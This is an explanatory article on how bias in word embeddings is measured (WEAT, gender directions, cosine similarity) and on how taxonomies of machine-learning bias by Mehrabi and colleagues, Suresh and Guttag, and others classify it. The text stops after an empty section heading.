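# Taxonomies of Bias in Machine Learning and How They Apply to Word Embeddings

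## Word embeddings, how their bias is scored, and what "bias" means

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A learning algorithm computes the vectors from a large body of text, the corpus, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Many language programs use embeddings, including web search, machine translation, chatbots and software that reads CVs. Embeddings are also a standard example of bias in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers have drawn up several taxonomies of bias, which sort the ways a system can come to treat or portray groups of people unfairly, but these taxonomies differ on where word embeddings belong.

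Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, examined word vectors learned from about 840 billion words of web text. They compared eight science words, such as "physics", "NASA" and "experiment", with eight arts words, such as "poetry", "dance" and "symphony". The science words were closer to male terms ("brother", "he") and the arts words were closer to female terms ("sister", "she"). The gap scored 1.24 on a scale where 0.8 counts as large. The final version, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, appeared in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

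The source of the association is unclear. It may come from society, if men hold more scientific posts and writers report this. The algorithm may have amplified a weak pattern in the text. Or the association may result from the test, since someone had to choose the sixteen words and how to measure the association. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of female patients and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker's model for rating job applicants scores women too low. He adds more women's CVs, but this doesn't help because the model learns from human ratings, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

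### From text to vectors

To make an embedding, researchers first choose a corpus of texts. A program then goes through the corpus word by word and records which other words fall within a context window, a few words on either side. In "the physicist adjusted his telescope", a window of two words on either side of "physicist" contains "the", "adjusted" and "his". Each of these pairings is a co-occurrence. The counts for the whole corpus can be put in a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, where the row for "physicist" shows how often every other word appeared near it. GloVe, one of the two best-known embedding methods, fits its vectors to a table of this kind, while the other, word2vec, learns directly from the running text.

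Training compresses the pattern in the text into a short list of numbers, or vector, for each word. The web-text vectors in the science and arts test use only 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words. The algorithm adjusts these numbers step by step until the vectors reproduce the pattern as closely as their length allows. Words that share neighbours end up with similar vectors, even if they seldom occur side by side.

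This is why an embedding can pick up associations that simple counting misses. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. Counting these phrases would therefore associate "nurse" with men. But in the vectors they studied, from Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

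The embedding pipeline has six stages: choosing texts, counting, training, testing the vectors, repairing them if the test shows bias, and using them in an application. Bias can enter at any stage. Suresh and Guttag divide machine learning in general into similar stages, from data collection to deployment. They add that the process is a loop, because decisions made with a model change the world that the next data comes from.

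### Cosine similarity and the WEAT score

The usual measure of how near two words lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

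The similarity between two words is, by itself, little evidence of bias. "Nurse" is fairly close to "woman", but also to "man", since all three words refer to people. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore look at the difference between the two similarities. Single words are also unreliable because many have several senses. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation or a verb. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which addresses both problems by comparing sets of words. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how much faster people sort words when the pairing feels natural to them (flowers with pleasant words, say) than when it does not. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

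The test needs four sets of words. Two are targets, S and T, here science and arts words. The other two, A and B, are attributes, here male and female terms. In the notation of Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, the first step gives each target word c an association:

g(c) = mean of cos(c, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(c, b) over all b in B

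A positive g(c) means that the word lies nearer to the male terms, a negative one that it lies nearer to the female terms. The second step compares the two target sets and yields the effect size:

d = (mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / (standard deviation of g over all words in S and T)

Take some invented numbers, in which "physics" has an association of 0.10, "chemistry" 0.06, "poetry" −0.04 and "dance" −0.08. The science mean is 0.08 and the arts mean is −0.06, so the means differ by 0.14. The four values average 0.01 and deviate from that by 0.09, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.09. The squared deviations add up to 0.0212; dividing by three and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.084. The effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67.

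Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the associations, so the effect size would still be 1.67 if all four were ten times smaller. It measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, and a large score can come from small differences in cosine. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the maximum as 2.0, which holds if the variance is an average over all the words. With the sample formula and only four words, the maximum is 1.73.

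WEAT also comes with a significance test. The tester pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts how many splits separate the words at least as well as the real one. The four target words in the example allow only six splits. The real split beats the other five, but a random split has a one in six chance of doing as well, so the result is weak evidence. The science and arts test has eight words a side, which allows 12,870 splits.

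An earlier laboratory study gave the science and arts test to 83 people, with mathematics and language words mixed in, and found an effect size of 1.47. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with the 1.24 for the web-text vectors. The human test measures variation among people, whereas the "subjects" of WEAT are words, and nobody can observe how the millions of writers behind a corpus differ from one another.

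Comparisons between embeddings are safer, at least when they use the same word lists. Brunet and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors on two corpora, while Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) scored pretrained ones in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*.

| Embedding | Corpus | Science/arts effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Web crawl, 840 billion words | 1.24 | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
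| GloVe | Simple English Wikipedia | 0.957 (± 0.150) | Brunet and colleagues |
| GloVe | New York Times, 20 years | 1.14 (± 0.124) | Brunet and colleagues |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and newswire | 1.09 | Ono and colleagues |
| word2vec | Google News | 1.14 | Ono and colleagues |

The figures after ± show how much the score moved between training runs on the same text that differed only in their random seed.

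The association appears across more than one corpus and algorithm, but its score also depends on how similarity is measured. Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, which they seldom do, so Ono and colleagues rescaled each set of vectors to even out the spread and ran the test again. GloVe's score fell from 1.09 to 0.94 and stayed significant. The word2vec score fell from 1.14 to 0.59, which chance could explain. The score for BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, rose from 0.48 to 1.15. Society, the texts and the training were the same for both measurements. Ono and colleagues read such shifts as a sign that the measurements are unreliable, and caution against taking a vanished score as proof that the bias was never there.

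An older alternative to WEAT scores words along a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this direction by taking the difference between the vectors in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and extracting the main direction these differences share. Projecting a word's vector onto the gender direction measures how far the vector extends along it, which gives a single number for how female or male the word leans.

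The most female occupations on the line from "he" to "she" in the Google News vectors were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The positions agreed moderately well with what American crowd workers judged to be stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.51). The general approach is still used. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, old and new. Abstract terms leaned male in every model. The link is weak, with an average correlation of −0.174 between how masculine a term is and how concrete it is, but it appears across the whole vocabulary, not just in words for jobs.

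### Three meanings of "bias"

A high WEAT score is a "bias" in one sense of the word but not necessarily in others. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed how the field uses the term and found meanings that overlap and sometimes contradict each other. Three of these meanings matter for embeddings.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic error, in which a measurement or sample misses the true value in the same direction each time. Hellström and colleagues give the example of Street Bump, an app that detected potholes through the motion sensors in people's phones. Because smartphones were unevenly spread across the city, the reports were too. A corpus can be biased in this way if it contains too much of one kind of text.

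In the theory of learning, bias means the assumptions that a learner brings to its data. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them only memorise it. A learner that is to cope with new cases has to prefer some functions over others, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980. The usual name now is inductive bias. Restricting each word to 300 numbers is an assumption of this sort. Without any such assumptions there would be no learning at all, so inductive bias is not a fault in itself. (The "bias terms" in the formula for GloVe are something else again, constants that the algorithm adds for each word.)

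The third meaning, the one used in newspapers, is moral and legal, and refers to unfair treatment or portrayal of a group. Hellström and colleagues propose the term "model bias" for what shows up in the finished model, to distinguish it from its possible causes. The distinction is useful because the other two kinds of bias don't necessarily lead to unfairness. For example, a corpus with hardly any text about insects will produce poor vectors for insects, but no group of people is worse off. Taxonomies of bias are mostly about unfairness, but they list sampling errors and modelling assumptions among its causes, which is one reason the terminology is confusing.

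Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" more broadly still, for any regularity that a program picks up from data, and call the harmful ones "prejudice". They need the second word because a harmless association and a harmful one can get almost the same score from the same formula. Flowers lie nearer to pleasant words than insects do, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American first names lie nearer to pleasant words than African American names do, with an effect size of 1.41. Only the second association is cause for concern, and recognizing this takes knowledge of the society in which people will use the vectors, because no calculation on the vectors can distinguish the two.

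### Accurate associations that still do harm

One might think that an association is unfair only if it is false. The evidence on occupations makes this hard to maintain. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 occupation words and compared the female association of each with the share of women in that job, according to American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. In this respect the vectors are a good record of who does what work. (They are not necessarily exact: if every occupation leaned twice as far towards its typical gender, the correlation would be the same.)

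Suresh and Guttag hold that a system can reflect the world accurately and still harm people, and they use word embeddings as their example. The harm arises when a fact about a group affects how the system treats one of its members. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory listed 127 students on nearly identical pages. Word vectors can improve the results by letting the search engine treat "graduate research assistant" as close in meaning to "PhD student". But the vectors also place computing terms closer to male first names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the search engine would rank John's higher. Most computer scientists may well be men, but Mary is as much a doctoral student as John, and the ranking makes her harder to find.

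Hellström and colleagues distinguish the world as it is from the world as it should be. A model that predicts whether a bank will grant a loan should copy the bank's prejudices, or its predictions will be wrong, but a model used to advise the bank on whom to lend to should not copy them. Both models could use the same word vectors, so whether the vectors' associations are a defect depends partly on how they are used.

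Researchers commonly divide the resulting harms into two kinds, a division that Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, set out in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays people in a stereotyped, demeaning or otherwise unfair way because of their identity. The Google News vectors did this when they completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker". Allocative (or "allocational") harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs. An example is an employer's search tool that ranks Mary lower.

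According to Suresh and Guttag, allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to measure and more people recognise it as harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, notes that representational harm often comes earlier in the chain of events that leads to allocative harm. Representational harm can also do damage without leading to allocative harm, as when a stereotype is used to justify oppression. The distinction matters for embeddings because WEAT and the gender direction detect associations, which bear directly on how groups are portrayed, but don't measure allocative outcomes such as who gets a job.

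Recent work on hiring shows how wide that gap is. The model in *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), designed to match people and jobs, has a significant association of engineering with men and arts with women, and a stronger one than the general-purpose model it was built from. That makes an allocative harm plausible, but the test involved no applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, came closer to testing a decision by having six language models act as recruiters and rate how well a job suited candidates who were identical except for gender. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the women's ratings. WEAT scores showed bias in the same direction, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. But when the researchers varied the parts of the set-up separately, they found that the main cause was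 the explicit gender label in the candidate's profile. The agreement between the vectors and the ratings is not enough to show that one caused the other.

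## The list of bias types by Mehrabi and colleagues

A taxonomy of bias names the possible causes of a high WEAT score. In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), Mehrabi, Morstatter and three colleagues at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute collected a long list of such names from earlier work. The survey covers machine learning in general and devotes only a small part of its text to word embeddings. It traces unfairness both to biased data and to algorithms that can make unfair decisions even when the data are unbiased.

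### The two versions

Mehrabi and colleagues posted their survey online in 2019 with a single list of 23 numbered types of bias. The revised version, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021, has 19 types in three groups. Both numbers appear because the early version still circulates. For example, a Purdue University course site posted the September 2019 text for a spring 2026 class.

Four entries account for the difference. Mehrabi and colleagues dropped cause-effect bias (mistaking a correlation for a cause), observer bias (researchers projecting their expectations onto a study) and funding bias (reporting results that suit the funder). All three are faults in how people do research. They also made Simpson's paradox a subtype of aggregation bias instead of a separate numbered entry.

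The revision also changed the list's heading from "Bias in Data" to "Bias in Data, Algorithms, and User Experiences". The 2019 heading did not fit algorithmic bias, which Mehrabi and colleagues define as bias that is not in the data. The 2019 version already had a diagram that arranged the types in a loop, but it came after the list. The revised list follows the order of the loop.

### Round the loop

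The loop has three points (data, algorithm and users) and an arrow from each to the next. Mehrabi and colleagues explain it with the example of a search engine. The engine puts certain results at the top of the page, and users mostly click on those (the arrow from algorithm to users). The engine records the clicks (users to data) and uses the record to decide what to show next time (data to algorithm).

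Suppose two pages are equally useful and the search engine happens to put page A above page B. If 70 of every 100 users click the top result and 30 click the one below (these numbers are invented), A leads by 40 clicks after 100 users. An engine that treats clicks as a sign of quality will keep A on top, and after 1,000 users the lead is 400. From the clicks, A now seems to be the better page, although the pages differed only in position.

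### The 19 types

Most of the definitions come from other people's work. Five come from Suresh and Guttag, and another five come from *Social Data* by Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), which Mehrabi and colleagues cite in a 2016 version. *Social Data* covers the pitfalls of research on social media posts, links between users and similar data. Three definitions come from the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, and one comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on biased computer systems. The remaining five have various sources or none.

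| Arrow | Type | Meaning | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to algorithm | Measurement | A recorded feature is a poor stand-in for what it should measure | Suresh and Guttag |
| | Omitted variable | The model lacks an important variable | Various |
| | Representation | The sample lacks the diversity of the population | Suresh and Guttag |
| | Aggregation | A conclusion about the whole population is false for individuals | Suresh and Guttag |
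| | Sampling | The sampling of subgroups is not random | None given |
| | Longitudinal data fallacy | An analyst mixes groups that joined at different times and misreads the trend | None given |
| | Linking | Links between users misrepresent their behaviour | Olteanu and colleagues |
| Algorithm to user | Algorithmic | The algorithm adds a bias that is not in the input data | Baeza-Yates |
| | User interaction | The interface and users' own habits skew what they click | Baeza-Yates |
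| | Popularity | Popular items get more exposure, whatever their quality | Various |
| | Emergent | The population or its values change after the design is complete | Friedman and Nissenbaum |
| | Evaluation | The benchmark is unsuitable or unbalanced | Suresh and Guttag |
| User to data | Historical | The world itself is unequal, and the data reflect it | Suresh and Guttag |
| | Population | A platform's users differ from the target population | Olteanu and colleagues |
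| | Self-selection | People decide for themselves whether to take part | A web page on statistics |
| | Social | Other people's actions sway a person's judgement | Baeza-Yates |
| | Behavioral | Users behave differently on different platforms | Olteanu and colleagues |
| | Temporal | Populations and behaviour change over time | Olteanu and colleagues |
| | Content production | Users differ in the words, grammar and structure of what they write | Olteanu and colleagues |

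Several of these types concern clicks, ratings or friendship links and have little to do with a corpus. Nine matter more for text.

### The types that matter for text

Historical bias gets into data even if the sampling and the choice of features are perfect. The survey's example is a 2018 image search for women CEOs, which returned few pictures of women because women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The results reflected reality, and Mehrabi and colleagues leave open whether a search engine should do so. In word embeddings, the association of an occupation word with women or men is historical bias if it arises because writers accurately report who does that job.

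Representation bias comes from how people sample a population. The survey's example is photo collections used to train image recognition systems. In a sample from one of them, Open Images, almost a third of the pictures came from the United States, and 60% came from the six most represented countries, all in North America and Europe. A text corpus has the same problem if it contains hardly any text by or about some group.

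Population bias is a mismatch between the people on a platform and the people a researcher wants to study. For example, women are more likely to use Pinterest or Instagram, while men are more active on Reddit and Twitter. A Reddit corpus meant to represent the general public will therefore contain too much text by men.

Content production bias is the type most directly about language. Men and women, and people of different ages and countries, use language differently. These differences are normal and need not harm anyone, but they become a problem when combined with population bias, where one group's usage is treated as representative of everyone's.

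Temporal bias arises because people and their habits change. On Twitter, people often start discussing an event with a hashtag and then carry on without it, so a researcher who collects posts by hashtag misses the later part of the conversation. Embeddings have a related weakness because they give each word one vector for the whole corpus. Vectors trained on 20 years of newspapers therefore blend the usage of all those years.

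Measurement bias arises when a proxy distorts what it is meant to measure. American judges use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It treats earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as a measure of risk. But police patrol minority communities more heavily and so arrest more people there, which makes arrests a distorted measure of crime. In an embedding, co-occurrence is a proxy for meaning, and it can also mislead, as the frequency of "male nurse" does.

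Aggregation bias arises when someone draws false conclusions about individuals from data on a whole population. In the 2019 version, Mehrabi and colleagues describe an imaginary nutrition study in which people who eat more pasta have a higher body mass index. But among athletes, people with normal activity levels and people who don't exercise, taken separately, those who eat more pasta have a lower index, so advice based on the overall trend would be backwards. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It also occurred in real data on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which seemed to admit women less readily than men. Within individual departments, women did as well as men or slightly better, but women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

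Simpson's paradox can also occur in a corpus. Take some invented numbers for how often the writers on a newspaper call people "brilliant":

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Arts pages | 90 of 900 mentions (10%) | 8 of 100 mentions (8%) |
| Science pages | 30 of 100 mentions (30%) | 225 of 900 mentions (25%) |
| Whole newspaper | 120 of 1,000 mentions (12%) | 233 of 1,000 mentions (23%) |

The arts writers and the science writers both use the word at a higher rate for women than for men, but in the newspaper as a whole, which the algorithm learns from, the word appears almost twice as often with men.

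The survey defines algorithmic bias as bias that is "not present in the input data and is added purely by the algorithm". The revised version adds examples of design choices that can cause it, such as the function that training optimises, or fitting one model to all the data instead of treating subgroups separately. It also mentions statistically biased estimators, a point from David Danks and Alex John London.

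Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on an unsuitable benchmark. Mehrabi and colleagues give the examples of Adience and IJB-A, two sets of photographs for testing face recognition, in which 86.2% and 79.6% of the people have light skin. A model can do well on such a test and still fail on dark-skinned faces. A few pages later, they use the same two sets as examples of biased data. This is consistent, because a benchmark is also a data set and can be unrepresentative in the same ways as training data.

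### Whether the types are in the right places

Mehrabi and colleagues explain the arrangement only briefly, saying that they put each type on the arrow where they thought it was "most effective", a term they don't define. They seem to have used more than one criterion. Population bias is on the arrow where it arises, since it comes from who uses a platform. Algorithmic bias arises inside the algorithm, which lies between two arrows, but they put it on the arrow from the algorithm to the user because that is where its effects go.

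Historical bias is on the arrow from user to data because people generate much of the data and bring their society's inequalities into it. This placement fits a corpus quite well if "users" means everyone who writes. It fits the CEO example less well, because the people who used the search engine did not decide who runs large companies, and the inequality existed before anyone searched.

However, a loop can make historical bias worse. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a website that recommends an item to users with high predicted interest. One group of users started with an average interest of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other with 0.3. Each recommendation raised a user's interest and each omission lowered it, so the groups drifted further apart. The loop widened a gap that the researchers had built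 into the simulation. The arrow from user to data therefore accounts for part of historical bias, and the rest comes from outside the loop.

Mehrabi and colleagues' placement of evaluation bias on the arrow from algorithm to user is harder to defend. They say this arrow covers biases that affect how users behave, but developers usually test a model before users see it, and a poor benchmark doesn't directly change anyone's behaviour. One could reply that developers use tests to decide which models to release, so a bad test lets a bad model reach users.

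Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, arrive at the same arrow for a different reason. They sort more than forty sources of bias by the stage of a research project, from the literature review to publication, and place evaluation bias in the interpretation of results. The "user" at that stage is the researcher who reads the algorithm's output. They also add two arrows, from user to user (as when a biased researcher presents results to others) and from data to user (as when an analyst mistakes a correlation in the data for a cause). The scheme therefore includes researchers, which is necessary for embeddings because researchers choose the words in a WEAT test. Those word lists come from neither the algorithm nor its users as the original loop defines them.

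Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski define bias as systematic error and do not count a real, correctly measured difference between groups as bias, however unfair it is. But they also place historical bias in the data collection stage and describe it as arising even from perfectly measured data, which makes it hard to see what the error would be under their definition.

### Separating the algorithm's share from the data's

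Calling a bias algorithmic requires measuring the input to show that the bias was not already there. This is easiest when the same measure works for both the input and the output. Mehrabi and colleagues report a study of imSitu, a collection of labelled photographs. Men were the people cooking in 33% of the cooking images used for training, but in only 16% according to the trained model. Against an even split, men were 17 percentage points short in the data and 34 points short in the output, so the model doubled the imbalance. Even here the definition doesn't quite fit, because the bias was present in the input and the algorithm "purely" added only the second 17 points.

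The survey also describes a measure for text, by Shikha Bordia and Samuel Bowman:

bias(w) = log( P(w | f) / P(w | m) )

Bordia and Bowman's bias score for a word w is log(P(w | f) / P(w | m)), where P(w | f) is the probability of the word given female terms such as "she" and "woman", and P(w | m) is its probability given male terms. If "kitchen" is twice as likely with female terms, its score is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it is equally likely with both, its score is 0. Bordia and Bowman calculated the score for a language model's training text and for the text the model generated. If "kitchen" scored 0.69 in the training text and 1.10 in the generated text (a ratio of three to one), the difference of 0.41 would be the model's contribution.

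Word vectors are harder to compare with their input because WEAT needs cosines between vectors, whereas a corpus consists of words and counts. The result can also depend on how one measures the corpus. Google News associates nurses with men if one counts the phrases "male nurse" and "female nurse", but the vectors associate nurses with women. Under a strict reading of the definition, the vectors' female association is algorithmic bias. But if the text around "nurse" resembles the text around female terms, the association was already in the corpus, and the phrase count was a poor way to look for it. The survey has no rule for choosing between the two measurements.

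### Overlapping types and the feedback loop

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their types overlap. They call sampling bias "similar to representation bias" and write that population bias produces unrepresentative data. They describe self-selection bias as a subtype of selection or sampling bias, yet they place it on the arrow from user to data and sampling bias on the arrow from data to algorithm. All four labels fit a corpus from an internet forum where men write most of the posts. The forum's members differ from the public (population), they chose to post (self-selection), the researcher did not draw a random sample (sampling), and the corpus has too little text by women (representation).

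Aggregation bias and algorithmic bias also overlap. The survey lists the choice between one model for everyone and separate treatment of subgroups as a cause of algorithmic bias, but this choice is also central to aggregation bias, which the survey places on the data-to-algorithm arrow. Its medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure for diabetes whose levels differ in complex ways across genders and ethnicities. One model will probably not suit everybody, even if every group is equally represented in the data. The bias therefore comes at least as much from the model as from the data, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski accordingly place aggregation bias in model selection and training.

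Mehrabi and colleagues call the types of bias "intertwined" because of a feedback loop. They explain more fully in the 2019 version that a trained model makes decisions, the decisions have outcomes, and the outcomes affect the data for the next round of training. A bias can therefore change type as it moves through the loop. In the search engine example, a bias in ranking becomes a bias in the data. They conclude that groups such as "data bias" and "user interaction bias" are too separate to describe this process, and that a classification should follow the loop.

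This explains only some of the overlaps. The four labels for the forum corpus apply the first time anyone trains a model on it, before any feedback. They overlap because the definitions come from several works with different purposes.

Pagan and colleagues give a more exact account of what feedback does. They reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five loops by the part of the system that a decision affects:

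| What the decision changes | Type of bias it can affect |
|---|---|
| Which people take part | Representation |
| What people are like | Historical |
| What the system records about them | Measurement |
| The outcome, before anyone observes it | Measurement |
| Which cases enter the training or test data | Representation, evaluation |

In the first loop, for example, a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it. The new training data then come from native speakers, and the recogniser gets even worse for non-native speakers. In a simulation of the same kind of loop, one group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. But feedback can also reduce bias. In another simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but the error disappeared as it collected more accurate information about the group. The approach also needs fewer categories.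 *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review that follows Pagan and colleagues, uses only representation, historical, measurement and evaluation bias.

Pagan and colleagues call a system without feedback an open loop, and many word embeddings fit this description. If a researcher trains vectors once on an archive of newspaper articles, the vectors cannot have influenced the articles. The loop closes only if people use the vectors in a product such as a search engine, the product affects what they write, and their writing becomes part of a later training corpus. Until then, the loop is a convenient way to arrange the types of bias but doesn't explain how the bias got into the vectors.

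### Word embeddings in the survey

The revised survey's section on natural language processing covers word embeddings, sentence encoders, language models, machine translation, coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and named entity recognition. Mehrabi and colleagues begin the passage on word embeddings with the "homemaker" analogy of Bolukbasi and colleagues, then describe several methods for removing bias and one critique of those methods. They do not assign any of their 19 types to word embeddings.

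Mehrabi and colleagues come closest to naming a cause of bias when they discuss ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. Male entities were nearly three times as common as female ones in its training corpus, which they write "automatically leads to gender bias". They don't say which type of bias this is. It could be representation bias, if the corpus has too little text about women, or historical bias, if the text accurately reports a world in which men hold most of the prominent positions. Elsewhere they mention that men produced 67.39% of the sentences in a large collection of European Parliament speeches, again without naming a type of bias.

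The passage on coreference resolution does apply a label to embeddings, "resource bias", but this label isn't in the list. It means that a program relies on word vectors that are already biased. The passage gives it as one of three sources of gender bias in coreference programs, along with the training data and unbalanced lists of gendered words. It treats the embedding as a cause of bias in another system and doesn't discuss where the embedding's own bias came from.

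Elsewhere in the revised version, Mehrabi and colleagues treat bias as unfairness that comes from collecting, sampling and measuring data, and discrimination as unfairness that comes from human prejudice and stereotyping. This distinction makes it even harder to assign a type to a stereotype that an embedding learns from a fair sample of what people write. The stereotype would count as discrimination, but also as historical bias, which by definition persists even with perfect sampling.

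Mehrabi and colleagues classify methods for reducing bias in embeddings. In the 2019 version, they list the method of Brunet and colleagues, which changes the corpus, as pre-processing, and that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which changes the finished vectors, as post-processing. These categories depend on what an engineer can change. Pre-processing requires access to the training data, while post-processing is the only option for someone who has just the finished model. The same biased embedding could receive either treatment, so the category does not indicate whether the bias lies in the text or in the vectors.

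## Other taxonomies, and where each puts word embeddings

Mehrabi and colleagues arranged their types of bias around a feedback loop and did not say which types word embeddings show. Most other taxonomies are shorter, with three to seven types. Some researchers sort biases by origin, some by the stage of development at which they enter a system, and some by the part of a language system that carries them. The category embeddings fall into depends largely on how the biases are sorted, and the researchers who mention embeddings by name disagree about where to put them.

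### Sorting by origin

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, well before word2vec and GloVe. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguish three origins. Pre-existing bias comes from society's institutions, practices and attitudes, or from the designers' personal attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from the way designers turn a human matter into something a computer can process. One of their examples is a program that matches organ donors with patients, where patients on later screens lose out if doctors favour the names on the first. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge, values or the users no longer match the design.

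An embedding can have pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. The association of science with men is pre-existing if writers took it from society. Squeezing all of a word's contexts into 300 numbers could cause technical bias. Vectors trained on 1990s newspapers could cause emergent bias today, because "husband" occurs almost only with women in those papers. Two men could not legally marry anywhere until 2001.

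Suresh and Guttag suggest that pre-existing bias corresponds to what they call historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes that the data reflect. The match is only partial, because pre-existing bias also covers the designers' attitudes. A researcher's assumptions about which words are "female" would count as pre-existing bias, even though they do not come from the corpus.

David Danks and Alex John London distinguish five types in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). They wrote mainly about machines such as self-driving cars, but their types apply to embeddings too:

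| Type | Meaning | Possible case in an embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Training data bias | The data deviate from the standard | A corpus in which scientists are nearly always "he" |
| Algorithmic focus bias | The algorithm uses information it should not, or ignores information it should use | Pronouns count as context for job titles |
| Algorithmic processing bias | The algorithm itself introduces a deviation | Training strengthens a weak association |
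| Transfer context bias | Someone uses the system outside its intended setting | News vectors in a program for medical records |
| Interpretation bias | A person or another system misreads the output | An employer treats closeness to "programmer" as a sign of skill |

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral or legal. The vectors for the occupation words deviate little from labour statistics, since their female associations closely follow the share of women in each job, but they deviate a lot from a moral standard under which job titles should have no gender association. Danks and London also point out that a deviation can be deliberate and useful, such as when an engineer adds a processing bias to offset a bias in the training data.

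### Sorting by stage

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) divided the sources of harm into five types: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias. Each belongs to a stage in the process that runs from the state of the world to the testing of a finished model. The 2021 version adds learning bias and deployment bias.

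Learning bias arises when modelling choices widen differences in performance between kinds of example. For instance, engineers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. The smaller model has less capacity and tends to keep information about the most frequent features, so its accuracy falls most on rare examples. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, as when some American judges use risk scores like those from COMPAS to help decide the length of sentences. The 2019 version had no type for such misuse, and aggregation bias was its only type for faults in the model itself.

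Suresh and Guttag also describe the stages as a chain of functions. Take their example of a program that rates applicants for a laboratory job. X stands for the applicants' real qualities and Y for how well they would do the work. Nobody can observe either directly, so the program has to learn from recorded stand-ins, X′ and Y′:

s: X_N → X_n (sampling)

r: X → X′ and t: Y → Y′ (measurement)

f_actual: X′ → Y′ (the learned function)

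k(f_actual, X′_m, Y′_m) = E (evaluation)

h(f_actual, x, z) = d (decision)

The function s picks a sample of n people from the target population of N. The function r turns their qualities into features, such as the words in a CV, and t turns their suitability into a label, such as a manager's rating. Training produces f_actual, which predicts recorded labels from recorded features, but the employer wants f_ideal, which would predict true suitability from true qualities. Then k calculates a score E from m test cases. Finally, h combines the model's output for a new applicant x with outside information z, such as an interview, to produce a decision d.

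In this notation, the colleague who added more women's CVs changed s. That didn't fix the problem because the managers' ratings were prejudiced, which is a fault in t.

The two versions differ on historical bias. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag put it in r and t, together with measurement bias, and concluded that changing the sample would probably not help with either. In 2021 they put it in X and Y, the world before anyone measures it. They still expect collecting more data in the same way to help little, but think a deliberately uneven sample might work. Suppose 100 sentences about physicists contain "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. Ten times as much text of the same kind would contain them 800 and 200 times, which is the same ratio. Using every "she" sentence four times would give 80 of each. Under the 2021 version, then, choosing an embedding's training texts differently might reduce historical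 bias.

### Translating the functions to embeddings

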